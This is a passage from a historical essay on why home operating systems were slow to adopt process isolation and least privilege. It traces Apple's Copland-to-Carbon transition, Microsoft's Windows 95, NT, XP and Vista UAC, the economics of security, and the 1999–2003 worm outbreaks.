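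Schulman nevertheless thought the compromise would sell. In 1994 he advised software companies to write for Windows 95 and ignore NT, arguing that customers accept a sudden break with the past only if the new product is at least ten times better. He was right about the market, as Windows 95 gained about fifty times as many users as NT over the 1990s.

### Copland

Apple had a similar problem but more trouble solving it. When it extended the classic Mac OS to run several programs at once, it put them all in one address space. Copland, Apple's main attempt to fix this in the mid-1990s, had a new kernel that could give each process its own address space.

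Apple planned to use those separate spaces only for background programs, such as mail and web servers. Every program with windows and menus would still share one space, because existing programs expected to find each other there. Copland would have marked program code as read-only and put blocked pages around each old program's memory, which would have caught some stray writes. But Thompson conceded in *Copland, Revisited* (1996) that one application could still corrupt another's data.

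Windows 95 gave newly written programs private memory, whereas in Copland even a new word processor would have shared its memory with every other interactive program. Apple intended to separate interactive programs in a later system, when compatibility with old software mattered less.

Copland never reached customers. Jim Gable, an Apple vice president, admitted to Thompson that the company would already have finished if it could have ignored existing software. But Cult of Mac blames Copland's failure on a growing list of promised features, and reports that the project had 500 engineers and a budget of $250 million a year in 1996. *August 22, 1996* (Seibold, 2010) reports that Ellen Hancock, a senior Apple executive, stopped the project that August and began looking for an operating system outside the company.

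### From Rhapsody to Carbon

At the end of 1996 Apple agreed to buy NeXT, the company Steve Jobs had founded after leaving Apple. NeXT's Unix-based system had isolated programs from one another since the 1980s. NeXT had no existing customers to accommodate when the system was new, but it had never attracted many since. Apple's plan, called Rhapsody, was to move Macintosh users onto this system.

Rhapsody ran old programs by putting the entire classic Mac OS inside a single isolated process. *Mac OS Compatibility on Rhapsody*, an Apple paper from January 1997, explains that old programs could still crash each other, but the rest of the computer would keep running, and the user could restart the old environment without restarting the computer. Programs that controlled hardware directly would not work. Neither would the compression extension described earlier, because new programs would bypass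 it when they used the disk and could leave files in an inconsistent state.

This was a good technical solution, but developers disliked it. Their existing programs would run in the old environment, without any of the benefits, unless they rewrote everything for NeXT's programming interface. Apple expected only 4 to 5 million Rhapsody users by mid-1999, compared with 27 million on the existing system, according to MacTech's *Jul 97 Viewpoint* (1997). Developers would therefore have to maintain two versions of each program for years. The Register (2011) names Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, among the companies that rebelled. Apple could not easily do without such companies, because many people bought a Macintosh to run their programs.

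In May 1998 Jobs, by then back in charge of Apple, announced a compromise called Carbon. According to TidBITS's *Jobs Outlines Mac OS Strategy at WWDC*, Apple's engineers went through more than 8,000 functions that the Mac OS offered to programs and found that about 6,000 could work with isolation. They then examined 100 existing programs and found that, on average, 90 percent of a program's calls were to those functions. A developer who replaced the other 10 percent would have a program that ran in its own protected memory.

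Adobe had a rough version of Photoshop running on Carbon within two weeks. Developers at the announcement applauded when Greg Gilley, an Adobe vice president, told them that the program had crashed many times during the work but that he had never needed to restart the computer, as Computerworld New Zealand's *X marks the spot for Apple's OS map* reported.

Jobs promised that most programs would need one to five days of changes and could be ready to sell within two months, whereas Rhapsody required one to two years. His estimate was too optimistic. Apple had planned to release the new system, Mac OS X, in autumn 1999, but the finished version came out in March 2001. Apple's *More than 10,000 Developers Working on Mac OS X Solutions* (2001) counted just over 350 programs available for it that month. Adobe did not sell a Photoshop that ran directly on Mac OS X until 2002, four years after the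 demonstration.

### How both companies moved their customers

Mac OS X kept Rhapsody's treatment of programs that nobody had updated. They ran in an environment called Classic, where a crash could bring down other old programs but was not supposed to affect anything else. In January 2000, Apple expected most of the more than 13,000 existing Mac programs to run this way (Apple, 2000). Carbon gave developers an easier way to move their programs out of Classic, and they could write new ones with NeXT's interface, renamed Cocoa.

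Microsoft spread its transition over more years. From 1993 it encouraged developers to write 32-bit programs, most of which could run on both Windows 95 and NT. Games were harder to move because their makers wanted graphics almost as fast as direct hardware access allowed. In 1995 Microsoft introduced DirectX, a set of libraries that gave games quick access to the screen, sound card and joystick through drivers, without having to take over the machine.

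Drivers written for Windows 95 could not run on NT, so they had to be replaced too. Windows 98 and Windows 2000 introduced a common driver design for many kinds of device, which let hardware makers prepare before most of their customers moved to NT. Some makers never updated the drivers for older products, and their customers had to buy a new scanner or printer.

For programs that still didn't work properly, Windows XP included a database of known problems and small corrections called shims. A shim sits between a program and Windows and changes the result of particular requests. If a program would start only on Windows 95, a shim could report the version as Windows 95. Users could also turn on sets of shims through a compatibility menu. The shims ran inside the program's own process, so they gave it no access to other processes' memory. DOS and 16-bit Windows programs ran in the kind of simulated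 environment that NT had used since 1993.

### Who had to put up with the breakage

Most of these techniques were available long before 2001. OS/2 and NT were running many old programs in isolation by 1993, two years before Windows 95. DOS programs were often easier to isolate than Windows programs because DOS ran one program at a time, so its programs had rarely been able to use each other's memory. According to a discussion on OS/2 Museum, Windows/386 protected DOS sessions from each other by 1987 but kept its Windows programs in one shared address space.

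The technical obstacle was a smaller group of programs and drivers that needed direct access to hardware or to the system's data. No design could fully isolate these and still run them unchanged.

| System | Treatment of old programs | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| OS/2 1.0 | One DOS program at a time, unprotected | Users with several DOS programs |
| Windows NT | Isolated, but some failed | Owners of games and unusual hardware |
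| Windows 95 | Almost all worked | All users, through crashes |
| Rhapsody (planned) | Isolated together | Developers, who had to rewrite their programs |
| Mac OS X | Isolated together, with a cheaper way to update | Apple, and developers to a lesser extent |

Windows 95 spread the harm from supporting old software most widely. Even someone who owned only new programs had a less stable computer, because Microsoft had left memory open for other people's old ones. But a crash could have many causes, and few users would have traced it to a decision about compatibility. If a favourite game had stopped working after an upgrade, they would have known whom to blame. Microsoft could therefore risk crashes more easily than broken programs, even if the crashes did more harm in total.

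On the Macintosh, old software explains much of the seven-year gap after 1994. It weakened Copland's design and turned developers against Rhapsody. Apple's management also added to the delay by letting Copland grow out of control. Carbon dropped the functions that prevented isolation and kept the rest, an idea that did not depend on any invention made after 1994. Apple might have saved several years by trying it first, although early PowerPC machines had too little memory for a system as large as Mac OS X.

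Old software is a weaker explanation for the last years of the delay on the PC. Windows XP broke some programs and left some devices without drivers, and households bought it anyway. Microsoft could have asked buyers of new computers to accept the same problems in 1998, though more of them would have been affected because more of their software dated from the DOS years. Microsoft also partly controlled how quickly that software disappeared, since developers had little reason to stop using the old shortcuts while it sold a version of Windows that allowed them.

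## The case that vendors had little reason to sell protection

Researchers who study the economics of computer security argue that vendors understood isolation well enough but expected to earn less by selling it early, which would help explain why Microsoft kept selling a poorly protected version of Windows.

### Who pays for a failure

The argument grew out of a puzzle about cash machines. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), compares how American and British banks handled disputed withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, even though the rule seemed to favor them. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), explain that bank staff knew nobody would take customers'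 complaints seriously, so they became careless.

Moore and Anderson (2011) turn this into a general rule: systems tend to fail when the person responsible for protecting them is not the one who suffers. Home computers fitted the rule well. When Windows 95 crashed, its owner lost work, but Microsoft lost money only if the owner went on to buy a different system. Anderson cites an estimate that the support costs Microsoft left to its users greatly exceeded the company's turnover. That estimate depends on how one values users' time, but the costs were clearly large.

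Some of the harm fell on people other than the computer's owner. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computers, but not even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon. This applies more to limits on hostile programs than to memory protection, since a stray pointer mostly harms the computer's own user.

### The race for developers

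An operating system becomes more useful as more people use it, which is called a network effect. Developers write for the system with the most users, and the larger choice of programs then attracts more users. In the antitrust case United States v. Microsoft, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999) called the result an "applications barrier to entry". A new system needed programs to attract users, but developers had little reason to write them until the system had users.

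| System | Programs available, according to the court | Did it isolate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | More than 70,000 | NT did, Windows 95 and 98 only partly |
| Mac OS | More than 12,000 | No |
| OS/2 Warp | About 2,500 at its peak | Yes |
| BeOS, a system for multimedia work | About 1,000 | Yes |

Windows had far more programs than its rivals, which is all the argument requires. The Cato Institute, a think tank, challenged the judge's reliance on the 70,000 figure, and no household needed anything like that many programs.

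OS/2 Warp, which IBM introduced in late 1994, shows how little protection counted for against that advantage. It was cheap. OS2World's *Chart this*, a comparison from just before Windows 95 went on sale, lists it at $79 to $170, against an estimated $100 for the Windows 95 upgrade. IBM also spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers, but gave up in 1996. Even while it still had hopes for OS/2, IBM calculated that its own PC business would lose 70 to 90 percent of its sales volume if it didn't install Windows 95.

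In a market like this, the vendor that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, so Anderson considers it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Pleasing developers before users is also rational. Compulsory security makes developers' work harder, which makes the platform less attractive to the people it needs most. Anderson points out that even on NT, which had proper access controls, most applications either ran with administrator rights or needed dangerously powerful system services.

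Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* (2020) gives the most definite version of the theory, which is that a vendor racing for dominance will let every program run with full rights until its position is secure, and may add security afterwards. Anderson finds the same sequence in IBM's mainframe systems, telephone exchanges and the early Symbian phone system, but discusses them too briefly to test the theory.

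### A year's delay in numbers

Suppose a vendor can ship a new operating system today with 2,000 programs and no isolation. If it waits a year, it can add isolation, but only 1,200 programs will be ready. It has one rival. The following numbers are invented:

- Customers buy 10 million copies a year of the two systems together, and the vendor earns $50 on each copy it sells.
- The winner of the race sells 9 million copies a year and the loser sells 1 million.
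- The vendor has a 60 percent chance of winning if it ships now, and a 30 percent chance if it waits.

Over the next five years, it can expect to sell:

Ship now: (0.6 × 9 million + 0.4 × 1 million) × 5 = 29 million copies

Wait: (0.3 × 9 million + 0.7 × 1 million) × 4 = 13.6 million copies

Shipping immediately would bring in $1,450 million. To earn that from 13.6 million copies, the vendor would need about $107 per copy, so isolation would have to add $57 to the value of a $50 product. If the rival also had to wait a year, the vendor's chance of winning would stay at 60 percent and it would expect to sell 23.2 million copies, so isolation would need to add only $12.50.

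Now suppose the vendor has already won. It can keep selling its old system, at 9 million copies a year, while it works on isolation. Assume that the shortage of compatible programs then costs it 5 percent of its sales in the remaining four years, leaving 34.2 million copies with isolation. The extra price it needs comes from:

9 million × $50 + 34.2 million × ($50 + extra) = 45 million × $50

| Vendor's position | Extra income per isolated copy needed to justify waiting |
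|---|---|
| In a race, and the rival ships now | $57.00 |
| In a race, and the rival waits too | $12.50 |
| Already dominant | $2.63 |

Delay costs a vendor a lot during the race for dominance and little after it, so the theory expects vendors to add protection once they have won. But the cost after the race is still above zero, and that figure leaves out the cost of writing the new system. Even a dominant vendor needs customers who will pay a little more for isolation, or who might leave without it.

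### What buyers could see and what they wanted

Buyers might not have paid even $3. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which cars are good, but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, and once buyers realise that only bad cars are on offer, the price falls to $1,000. The good cars go unsold, even though people would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew to be good.

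Anderson and Moore argue that software works the same way, because buyers have no reason to believe a vendor's claims about security, and often the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is either. Microsoft's descriptions of Windows 95 and NT did little to help buyers choose between them. *Choosing a Workstation OS* (1997), a Microsoft support article for companies, introduces both as platforms for new programs with "greater performance and reliability". It recommends NT for developers and engineers, so Microsoft was steering programmers towards the protected system while most of their customers used Windows 95.

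The used-car analogy fits security holes better than crashes, because a hole can stay hidden for years while an owner notices crashes within weeks. Magazines could also test for crashes. Still, a family in a shop had no good way to estimate how many crashes NT would prevent on their own computer.

In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argues that well-informed buyers would often have refused protection as well. He defines risk as the probability of a loss multiplied by the cost of recovering from it. If a family has a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that would cost $300 to put right, the risk is $3 a year, and spending more than that on prevention makes no sense. Secure systems also take longer to build, so they lack the latest features, which people preferred to security because the danger was small.

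Lampson argues from what people bought. They complained about poor security but would not give up much money or convenience for it, and the only security products to succeed, firewalls and antivirus programs, needed almost no effort from the user. Lampson was at Microsoft, however, and this conclusion suited the company. Sales are also weaker evidence of what households wanted than they look, because most families never chose an operating system separately. The District Court found that PC makers installed Windows on the vast majority of their machines.

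The argument is also stronger for attacks than for crashes. A family whose PC crashes once a week, wasting ten minutes each time, loses almost nine hours a year. If the family values its time at $10 an hour, that is about $87 a year, or $260 over three years.

*Which Windows?* (1996), a buyer's guide, says that choosing NT over Windows 95 on a new PC added about $90 to the price. In 1995 the extra memory for NT would have cost at least another $205. At $295 in total, NT would have been a bad purchase even if it had prevented every crash. By 1998 the average new desktop already had more than the 32 MB that the guide recommends for NT, so the extra cost would have been only the $90. NT would then have been worth buying if it prevented about a third of the crashes and ran the family's programs. So Lampson's reasoning probably justified the typical household's choice in 1995, but not clearly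 in 1998.

Limiting rights requires daily effort from users, through passwords, separate accounts and approval prompts, whereas memory protection requires none once the programs work. The Shostack + Friends Blog (2009) quotes a paper that applies similar reasoning to security advice, arguing that it makes little sense to give everyone a daily chore to spare 0.01 percent of them a modest loss each year. Lampson's *Usable Security* (2009) describes users' usual response as "Say OK to any question about security". Users' reluctance therefore explains the slow arrival of least privilege better than it explains the wait for separate address spaces.

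### Protection for offices, Windows 95 for homes

Microsoft did sell protection to customers who could measure its value. Microsoft's *The Business Case for Windows NT Workstation 4.0 Today* (1998) promotes NT on reliability, fewer calls to the helpdesk and a lower total cost of ownership. A company with a thousand PCs pays for its own helpdesk, so it bears the cost of each crash and can count the calls to find out whether NT reduces crashes. Neither Anderson's rule about who suffers nor Akerlof's problem prevents the sale.

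The two products had very different prices and sales:

| | Windows 95 | Windows NT Workstation 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Price in 1996 | Up to $109 as an upgrade from Windows 3.x | $319, with no discount for Windows 95 owners |
| Main market | Homes and ordinary office PCs | Businesses and technical users |
| Sales | 65 million copies in its first sixteen months | About one user for every fifty on Windows 95, counting all versions of NT over the 1990s |

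The sales figures come from *Doing Windows, Part 10*, which also reports that Microsoft spent more than $250 million on the Windows 95 launch. The consumer press had given NT very little attention when it appeared two years earlier.

The price gap raises the possibility that Microsoft held protection back from home users on purpose. Anderson quotes Jules Dupuit, a French economist who wrote in 1849 about why railways ran third-class carriages without roofs. A roof would have cost little, but Dupuit argued that the railways wanted to frighten passengers who could afford second class out of travelling third. Similarly, if Windows 95 had been as stable as NT, fewer companies would have paid $319 for NT.

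Microsoft did use this technique elsewhere, limiting the networking in NT Workstation so that customers who wanted a powerful web server had to buy NT Server, at more than twice the price. It also did not much want NT to become a system for games, because corporate customers tended to look down on computers that were good at them. This gave Microsoft a commercial reason to keep the business and games markets separate.

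But there is no direct evidence that Microsoft weakened Windows 95 to sell NT, and the limits imposed by 4 MB machines and old programs are enough to explain the design. Microsoft also charged PC makers less for Windows if they agreed to make all their Windows machines powerful enough to run NT. The court suspected that this was meant to keep them from developing cheap network terminals, but it would have been an odd policy for a company trying to confine NT to offices. Later, with Windows XP, Microsoft could charge businesses more without leaving households unprotected. Both the Home and Professional editions isolated programs, and the more expensive Professional edition added other features, mainly for managing office networks.

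### Microsoft won too early

The theory's clearest prediction is about timing, and it fits the evidence poorly. The District Court found in 1999 that Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had been above 90 percent in every year of the previous decade. On that measure Microsoft had won the market by about 1990, but home users didn't get Windows XP until about eleven years later.

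Defenders of the theory can reply that the race was not really over. Microsoft was still spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year to persuade developers to write for Windows. It also competed with its own past products, since software never wears out and owners could keep using an old version. Developers were usually still earning good money from programs for the previous version, so Microsoft had to persuade them to support each new one, and breaking their programs would have made this harder.

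In late 1994, Netscape's web browser also became a threat to Microsoft. It ran on more than fifteen operating systems, and a program written for the browser alone could run on any of them. If enough developers wrote such programs, users would no longer need Windows. Bill Gates warned Microsoft's executives about this in a May 1995 memo, "The Internet Tidal Wave". From then until at least 1998, Microsoft had good reason to put its effort into the browser and other visible features.

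These replies have some force, but they don't fully rescue the prediction. Netscape doesn't explain the years before 1994. The court also found that Microsoft's difficulties with developers were far less serious than those facing a newcomer, and that customers would have no realistic alternative for several years. And if the race continues as long as any rival is possible, then a platform's position is never secure and the theory no longer predicts when protection will arrive.

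A better defence is that dominance made protection cheaper for Microsoft to add but gave it little reason to add it. In the numerical example, a dominant vendor still needed $2.63 a copy. If home buyers couldn't recognise isolation, they wouldn't pay for it, and if they had no alternative to Microsoft, the company wouldn't lose them by leaving it out. Dominance can then lengthen the delay. In *Microsoft*, a news story from a security conference, Judge (2002) reports that the company admitted it had not acted on security until customers were ready to pay.

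That admission concerns security in general, and Windows XP went on sale before Microsoft changed its priorities in 2002. The wish to avoid duplicate work probably also helped bring isolation to homes. Microsoft had been developing two separate families of Windows for eight years, and basing the home version on NT ended most of that duplication. Home users may have received isolation largely because it came with the system Microsoft wanted to keep.

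Anderson and Moore also predict that a vendor will add excessive security once it dominates its market, to lock customers in. *Economics* offers some support by citing a complaint that far more effort went into protecting premium video in Windows than into protecting users' credit card numbers. But process isolation didn't lock customers in, so this part of the theory explains copy protection better than it explains why Windows XP isolated processes.

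### Why Apple went ahead while weak

Apple looks like a stronger counterexample. In the late 1990s it was far behind, and the District Court found that Microsoft's share would have been well above 80 percent even with the Macintosh included. Apple still spent years moving to an isolated system and asked developers to change their programs for it, even though a weak platform should avoid burdening its developers.

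The numerical example suggests an answer. Waiting was so expensive because a vendor risked losing the race, and Apple had already lost it. Suppose Apple sells 1 million copies a year to loyal customers whether or not it waits, and loses 5 percent of its later sales because some programs are missing. It then needs the same extra $2.63 per copy as the dominant vendor, or $12.50 if it loses 20 percent of its later sales. Vendors have the most reason to leave out protection while customers are still choosing between platforms, and less once the market has settled, even if they are on the losing side.

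Apple, which did not license the Mac OS separately from its computers, could also recover the cost of a more stable system through the price or sales of the whole machine. Even $12.50 was only about 1 percent of the price of an average desktop in 1999. Microsoft sold most copies of Windows through PC makers, who would have had to install it whether or not it was stable.

Developers still had a great deal of power over Apple, as the theory predicts and as their revolt over Rhapsody had shown. Apple agreed to reduce the work they would have to do, but it kept isolation, which its customers could by then get by buying a PC with Microsoft's Windows NT.

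## The case that it took visible disasters

If buyers could not see protection in a shop and vendors earned little by adding it, something else had to push vendors to change. The fourth explanation is that they acted on known risks only after failures became public and expensive. Microsoft's history seems to fit. In January 2002, during the worst run of attacks Windows had suffered, Bill Gates ordered the company to put security first.

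### From Melissa to Blaster

Some of these attacks were viruses, which spread when someone opened an infected email attachment. Others were worms, which spread between machines over a network without anyone's help.

| Date | Attack | How it spread | Scale | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Melissa | A Word document that mailed itself to 50 of the victim's contacts | About a million email accounts | $1.1 billion |
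| May 2000 | ILOVEYOU | A script posing as a love letter, mailed to every contact | Millions of PCs | $8.75 billion |
| July 2001 | Code Red | A flaw in Microsoft's web server | 359,000 machines in 14 hours | $2.6 billion |
| September 2001 | Nimda | Email, web pages, shared folders and web servers | Worldwide within a day | $635 million |
| January 2003 | Slammer | A flaw in Microsoft's database server | At least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes | About $1 billion |
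| August 2003 | Blaster | A flaw in a network service built into Windows | At least 8 million PCs | No comparable figure |

The first four cost figures come from the research firm Computer Economics, which estimated the worldwide cost of clean-up work and lost output. The estimates are very rough. When Melissa's author pleaded guilty, American prosecutors put the damage at more than $80 million, less than a tenth of the firm's figure.

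Microsoft had usually defended itself by saying that its popularity made it a target and that very tight security would make software harder to use, according to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security*. Gates dropped that defence on 15 January 2002 in a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing", sent to every employee. When the company had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* recounts that he wanted computing to be as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. The designers of Multics had made much the same comparison in 1965.

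Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* credits ILOVEYOU, Code Red and Nimda with prompting the memo. The persistence of Gates's colleague Michael Howard, a security specialist, also helped. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Howard recalls spending two hours in December 2001 explaining software vulnerabilities to Gates, who read Howard's book on the subject within days. Soon afterwards the executive Craig Mundie proposed the themes that became the memo.

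Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the memo as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the earlier two because it came from the top. A USENIX slide, *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, citing The New York Times, reports that 7,000 Microsoft programmers were to stop development that February for security training.

*Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) cites an analyst who was surprised that Microsoft was only then hearing a complaint its customers had been making loudly for some time. Gates's example of a job well done was a change that stopped the Outlook email program from launching dangerous attachments. The Register replied that this simple change had taken years of public humiliation. Both comments support the view that it took visible disasters to change Microsoft's behavior,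 since private complaints had achieved little.

Households got the clearest benefit in August 2004, a year after Blaster, when Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2. This free update turned on the Windows firewall by default. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but Microsoft had left it off by default. The firewall refused network connections that the PC's owner had not asked for, and Blaster could infect a PC only through such a connection.

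### Process isolation came first

The dates don't fit this explanation for process isolation. Apple agreed to buy NeXT, whose operating system isolated programs from one another, more than two years before Melissa. Microsoft decided to base its next home version of Windows on NT in January 2000, four months before ILOVEYOU. It finished Windows XP in August 2001, a few weeks after Code Red, which was too little time to replace an operating system's kernel. Only Melissa came early enough to influence Microsoft's decision, and separate address spaces would not have stopped it.

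The worms' targets are even stronger evidence. Code Red, Slammer and Blaster attacked Windows NT and its descendants, which already isolated processes. Blaster did not infect Windows 95, 98 or Me, so a family that moved from Windows 98 to Windows XP in 2002 gained protection from stray pointers but became vulnerable to Blaster.

All three worms exploited a buffer overflow. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes of memory for an incoming message but doesn't check the message's length. The worm sends 400 bytes. The extra 300 overwrite other parts of the program's memory, including an address the processor uses to find its next instruction, and the processor starts running the worm's code. The MMU raises no fault, because the program is writing to its own memory. The worm now has all of that program's rights, which in Blaster's case were almost unlimited rights over the machine.

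Process isolation did address crashes, but no crash was a disaster comparable to Code Red. The closest was probably in April 1998, when Windows 98 crashed on stage at a trade show in front of Gates and a laughing audience. Microsoft still released it two months later, and followed it in 2000 with Windows Me, which still left shared memory open.

The total harm from crashes may well have been larger than the harm from the worms. In the earlier example, a weekly ten-minute crash cost a family about $87 a year. Across 50 million households that comes to:

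50 million × $87 = $4.35 billion a year

That is more than Computer Economics' figures for Code Red and Nimda combined. The number of households and the crash rate are only illustrative, but they show how a large loss can stay out of the news when people lose ten minutes at a time.

So disasters did not bring process isolation to home users. The lack of a disaster may still have let the other causes of the delay last longer, since no executive had to explain to reporters why Windows 98 shared memory between programs. This is hard to test. The time-sharing systems of the 1960s got memory protection without any public disaster, but their users could complain to the people who ran the machine.

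### Why home users ran as administrators

The attacks have more to do with the later step of limiting each program's rights. In lecture slides on the history of operating systems, Bellovin (2006) calls Windows XP the first Windows with few architectural concessions to earlier, unprotected systems, but he traces the habit of running as an administrator to those systems.

On Windows XP, an administrator could change anything on the machine, while a standard user could change only their own files and settings. But according to Microsoft's *Why User Account Control?*, Windows 2000 and XP made each new account an administrator by default. Even in 2008, about 75 percent of PCs had a single account with full administrative rights.

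TechNet Magazine's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* describes using a standard account on Windows XP as "extremely painful". For example, a standard user could not change the time zone, because Windows XP treated this as the same operation as changing the clock, which security systems rely on. The time zone only affects how Windows displays the time.

Many programs also failed under standard accounts, often for trivial reasons. A game might save its high scores in its own program folder. Windows lets only administrators write there, because a program that can change that folder can tamper with software that other people use. The game's developer and customers all use administrator accounts, so the developer never sees the problem and the customers never report it. A parent who gives a child a standard account then finds that the game no longer saves, and makes the child an administrator.

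In *Removing Admin Rights is (Still) the Safest Way to Run Windows 7* (Pender, 2010), Microsoft likewise said that software makers could come to depend on administrative rights without realising it. Because users had these rights, programs came to need them, and users then had to keep the rights to run the programs. Microsoft couldn't solve this just by changing the default account, because too many programs would have stopped working immediately.

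### How User Account Control works

Microsoft responded by introducing User Account Control (UAC) with Windows Vista in January 2007. Russinovich's *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* describes the mechanism in detail.

When an administrator logs in, Vista creates two tokens, which are records of the user's identity and rights. Windows attaches a token to each process and checks it when the process tries to open something. One token carries full administrative rights and the other carries only a standard user's rights. Vista starts ordinary programs with the weaker token, so a word processor can no longer replace parts of Windows just because its user is an administrator.

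A program that needs more rights declares this in a file that comes with it. Windows also guesses that a program is an installer from clues such as the word "setup" in its name. Windows then takes a picture of the screen, dims it, and shows an approval prompt on a separate desktop that the user's other programs can't draw on. An administrator clicks to continue, while a standard user needs an administrator's password. After approval, Windows starts the program with the stronger token.

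Old programs needed more help. When the game tries to save its scores in a protected folder, Vista quietly redirects the file to that user's private folder, and it looks there first when the game reads the scores back.

| Where the game runs | Result when it saves scores in its program folder |
|---|---|
| Windows 98 | Works, because Windows 98 has no such restriction |
| Windows XP, administrator account | Works |
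| Windows XP, standard account | Fails |
| Vista, old version of the game | Appears to work, but Windows writes to a private folder |
| Vista, version that declares itself written for Vista | Fails, so the developer has to fix it |

The last two rows show that Microsoft was lenient with existing programs and strict with new ones. Redirection had limits even for old software. For example, Vista did not redirect program files, so a game that tried to update itself without administrative rights still failed.

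Vista also gave every process one of four main integrity levels. Ordinary programs ran at medium and approved ones at high, and a process could not modify another process at a higher level or send it fake keystrokes. Internet Explorer ran at low in its protected mode, so an attacker who took it over could not easily change the user's settings but could still read their documents.

### Why Microsoft says UAC is not a security boundary

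Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, wrote that UAC's prompts were "conveniences and not security boundaries". He defined a boundary as a barrier that nothing can cross unless the security policy allows it. User accounts are one, because one user can't open another's private files without permission. UAC doesn't guarantee that separation, because approved and unapproved programs still belong to the same user.

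Suppose a harmful program is already running with ordinary rights, and the user downloads a genuine installer. The harmful program may be able to replace the installer, or one of the files it loads, before the user approves it. The approval prompt shows the program's name but not everything it will load. Approved programs also read settings from the user's profile, which the harmful program can change.

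Microsoft originally hoped to build a real boundary but dropped this goal during Vista's development for the sake of usability and compatibility with existing programs, Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*. Users expected their settings and add-ons to work in approved programs, so those programs had to share a profile with the rest. A stricter design would have made people switch to a separate account for administrative work, and Russinovich expected most of them to switch once and never go back.

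Under Microsoft's current security policy, a component is a boundary only if the policy names it as one. The Windows Club reports that the policy lists UAC under defence in depth, meaning protection that may slow an attack without reliably stopping it.

UAC would have done little against the attacks in the table above either. ILOVEYOU needed no administrative rights to overwrite the victim's pictures and mail itself to their contacts. Blaster entered through a service that already had extensive rights. Vista addressed that weakness more directly by reducing the rights of many background services. Russinovich conceded that malware could do most of what its authors wanted with a standard user's rights, including stealing or deleting all the user's data.

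### Pressing developers to change

UAC makes more sense as a way of changing other companies' software. *Why UAC is (mostly) not a security boundary* (onlyconnect, 2008) quotes Crispin Cowan, a Microsoft security expert, as saying that the lasting security value lay in letting everyone run as a standard user. Once Vista started every program with ordinary rights, developers could no longer assume that their programs would have administrator rights on customers' computers.

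The early results were irritating. Microsoft's *Reducing elevation prompts in RC1*, written while Vista was still in testing, says that a popular webcam program and Microsoft's own Messenger updater had asked for administrative rights at every login. Microsoft fixed both programs with shims, the small corrections it had used to keep old programs working on Windows XP.

Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of core operating system development, published figures in *User Account Control* from customers who had agreed to send Microsoft data.

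| Measure | Vista's first months | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

A session here lasts from login to logout, or 24 hours at most. The number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell by 78 percent:

(775,312 − 168,149) ÷ 775,312 = 0.78

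The drop of 607,163 overstates how many programs developers repaired. The count treats a program and its installer separately, and some prompts would have disappeared anyway because people install less software as a computer gets older. Still, a drop this large probably reflects real changes by developers, and other evidence supports this. Outside companies reduced their prompts so much that Windows's own components rose from 17 to 29 of the 50 most frequent causes, even though Microsoft was reducing its prompts too.

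Microsoft kept up this pressure on developers even when users asked for a list of trusted programs that could skip the prompt. Russinovich explains that Microsoft refused because developers might have their installers add their programs to the list instead of fixing them. Users therefore put up with some prompts so that developers would have a reason to remove them.

### How people answered the prompts

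Microsoft worried that people were clicking through prompts out of habit. The approval rate of about 90 percent is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because careful users could approve as many prompts as people who never read them. If one prompt in a thousand came from a harmful program and the rest came from things the user wanted to do, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 percent of them.

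Fathi's laboratory result is more informative. Only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a Vista prompt, and some did not remember seeing one at all. When Microsoft tested new designs, 83 percent could explain the prompt. But people pay more attention in a laboratory than when installing a printer at home, and someone who can explain a prompt may still fail to spot a dangerous one. Microsoft was also testing its own designs.

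Some of the prompts were redundant. Since Windows XP Service Pack 2, Internet Explorer had shown its own warning before running a downloaded program, so Vista users often had to answer two prompts in a row. Windows itself caused about 40 percent of all UAC prompts.

In Windows 7 (2009), Microsoft stopped showing prompts by default when people changed Windows settings, as its *User Account Control (UAC)* explains. It did this by letting many of its own components gain administrative rights automatically. Russinovich acknowledged that malware could exploit this, but argued that malware could get past Vista's prompts too. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post by a former employee on Microsoft's security blog, says the change introduced a huge hole in the Windows security model.

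Microsoft has since built something closer to the boundary it gave up. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) describes a feature of the same name that runs approved programs under a hidden account with its own profile. The user confirms each request with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and Windows discards the administrative rights when the program ends. Microsoft offers the feature for Windows 11 Home as well as the business editions. The 2025 blog post said it would eventually become the default, but Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) still lists it as off by default. Some programs need changes before they work with it, so old software is still slowing the adoption of least privilege nearly twenty years after Vista.

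### The outage of July 2024

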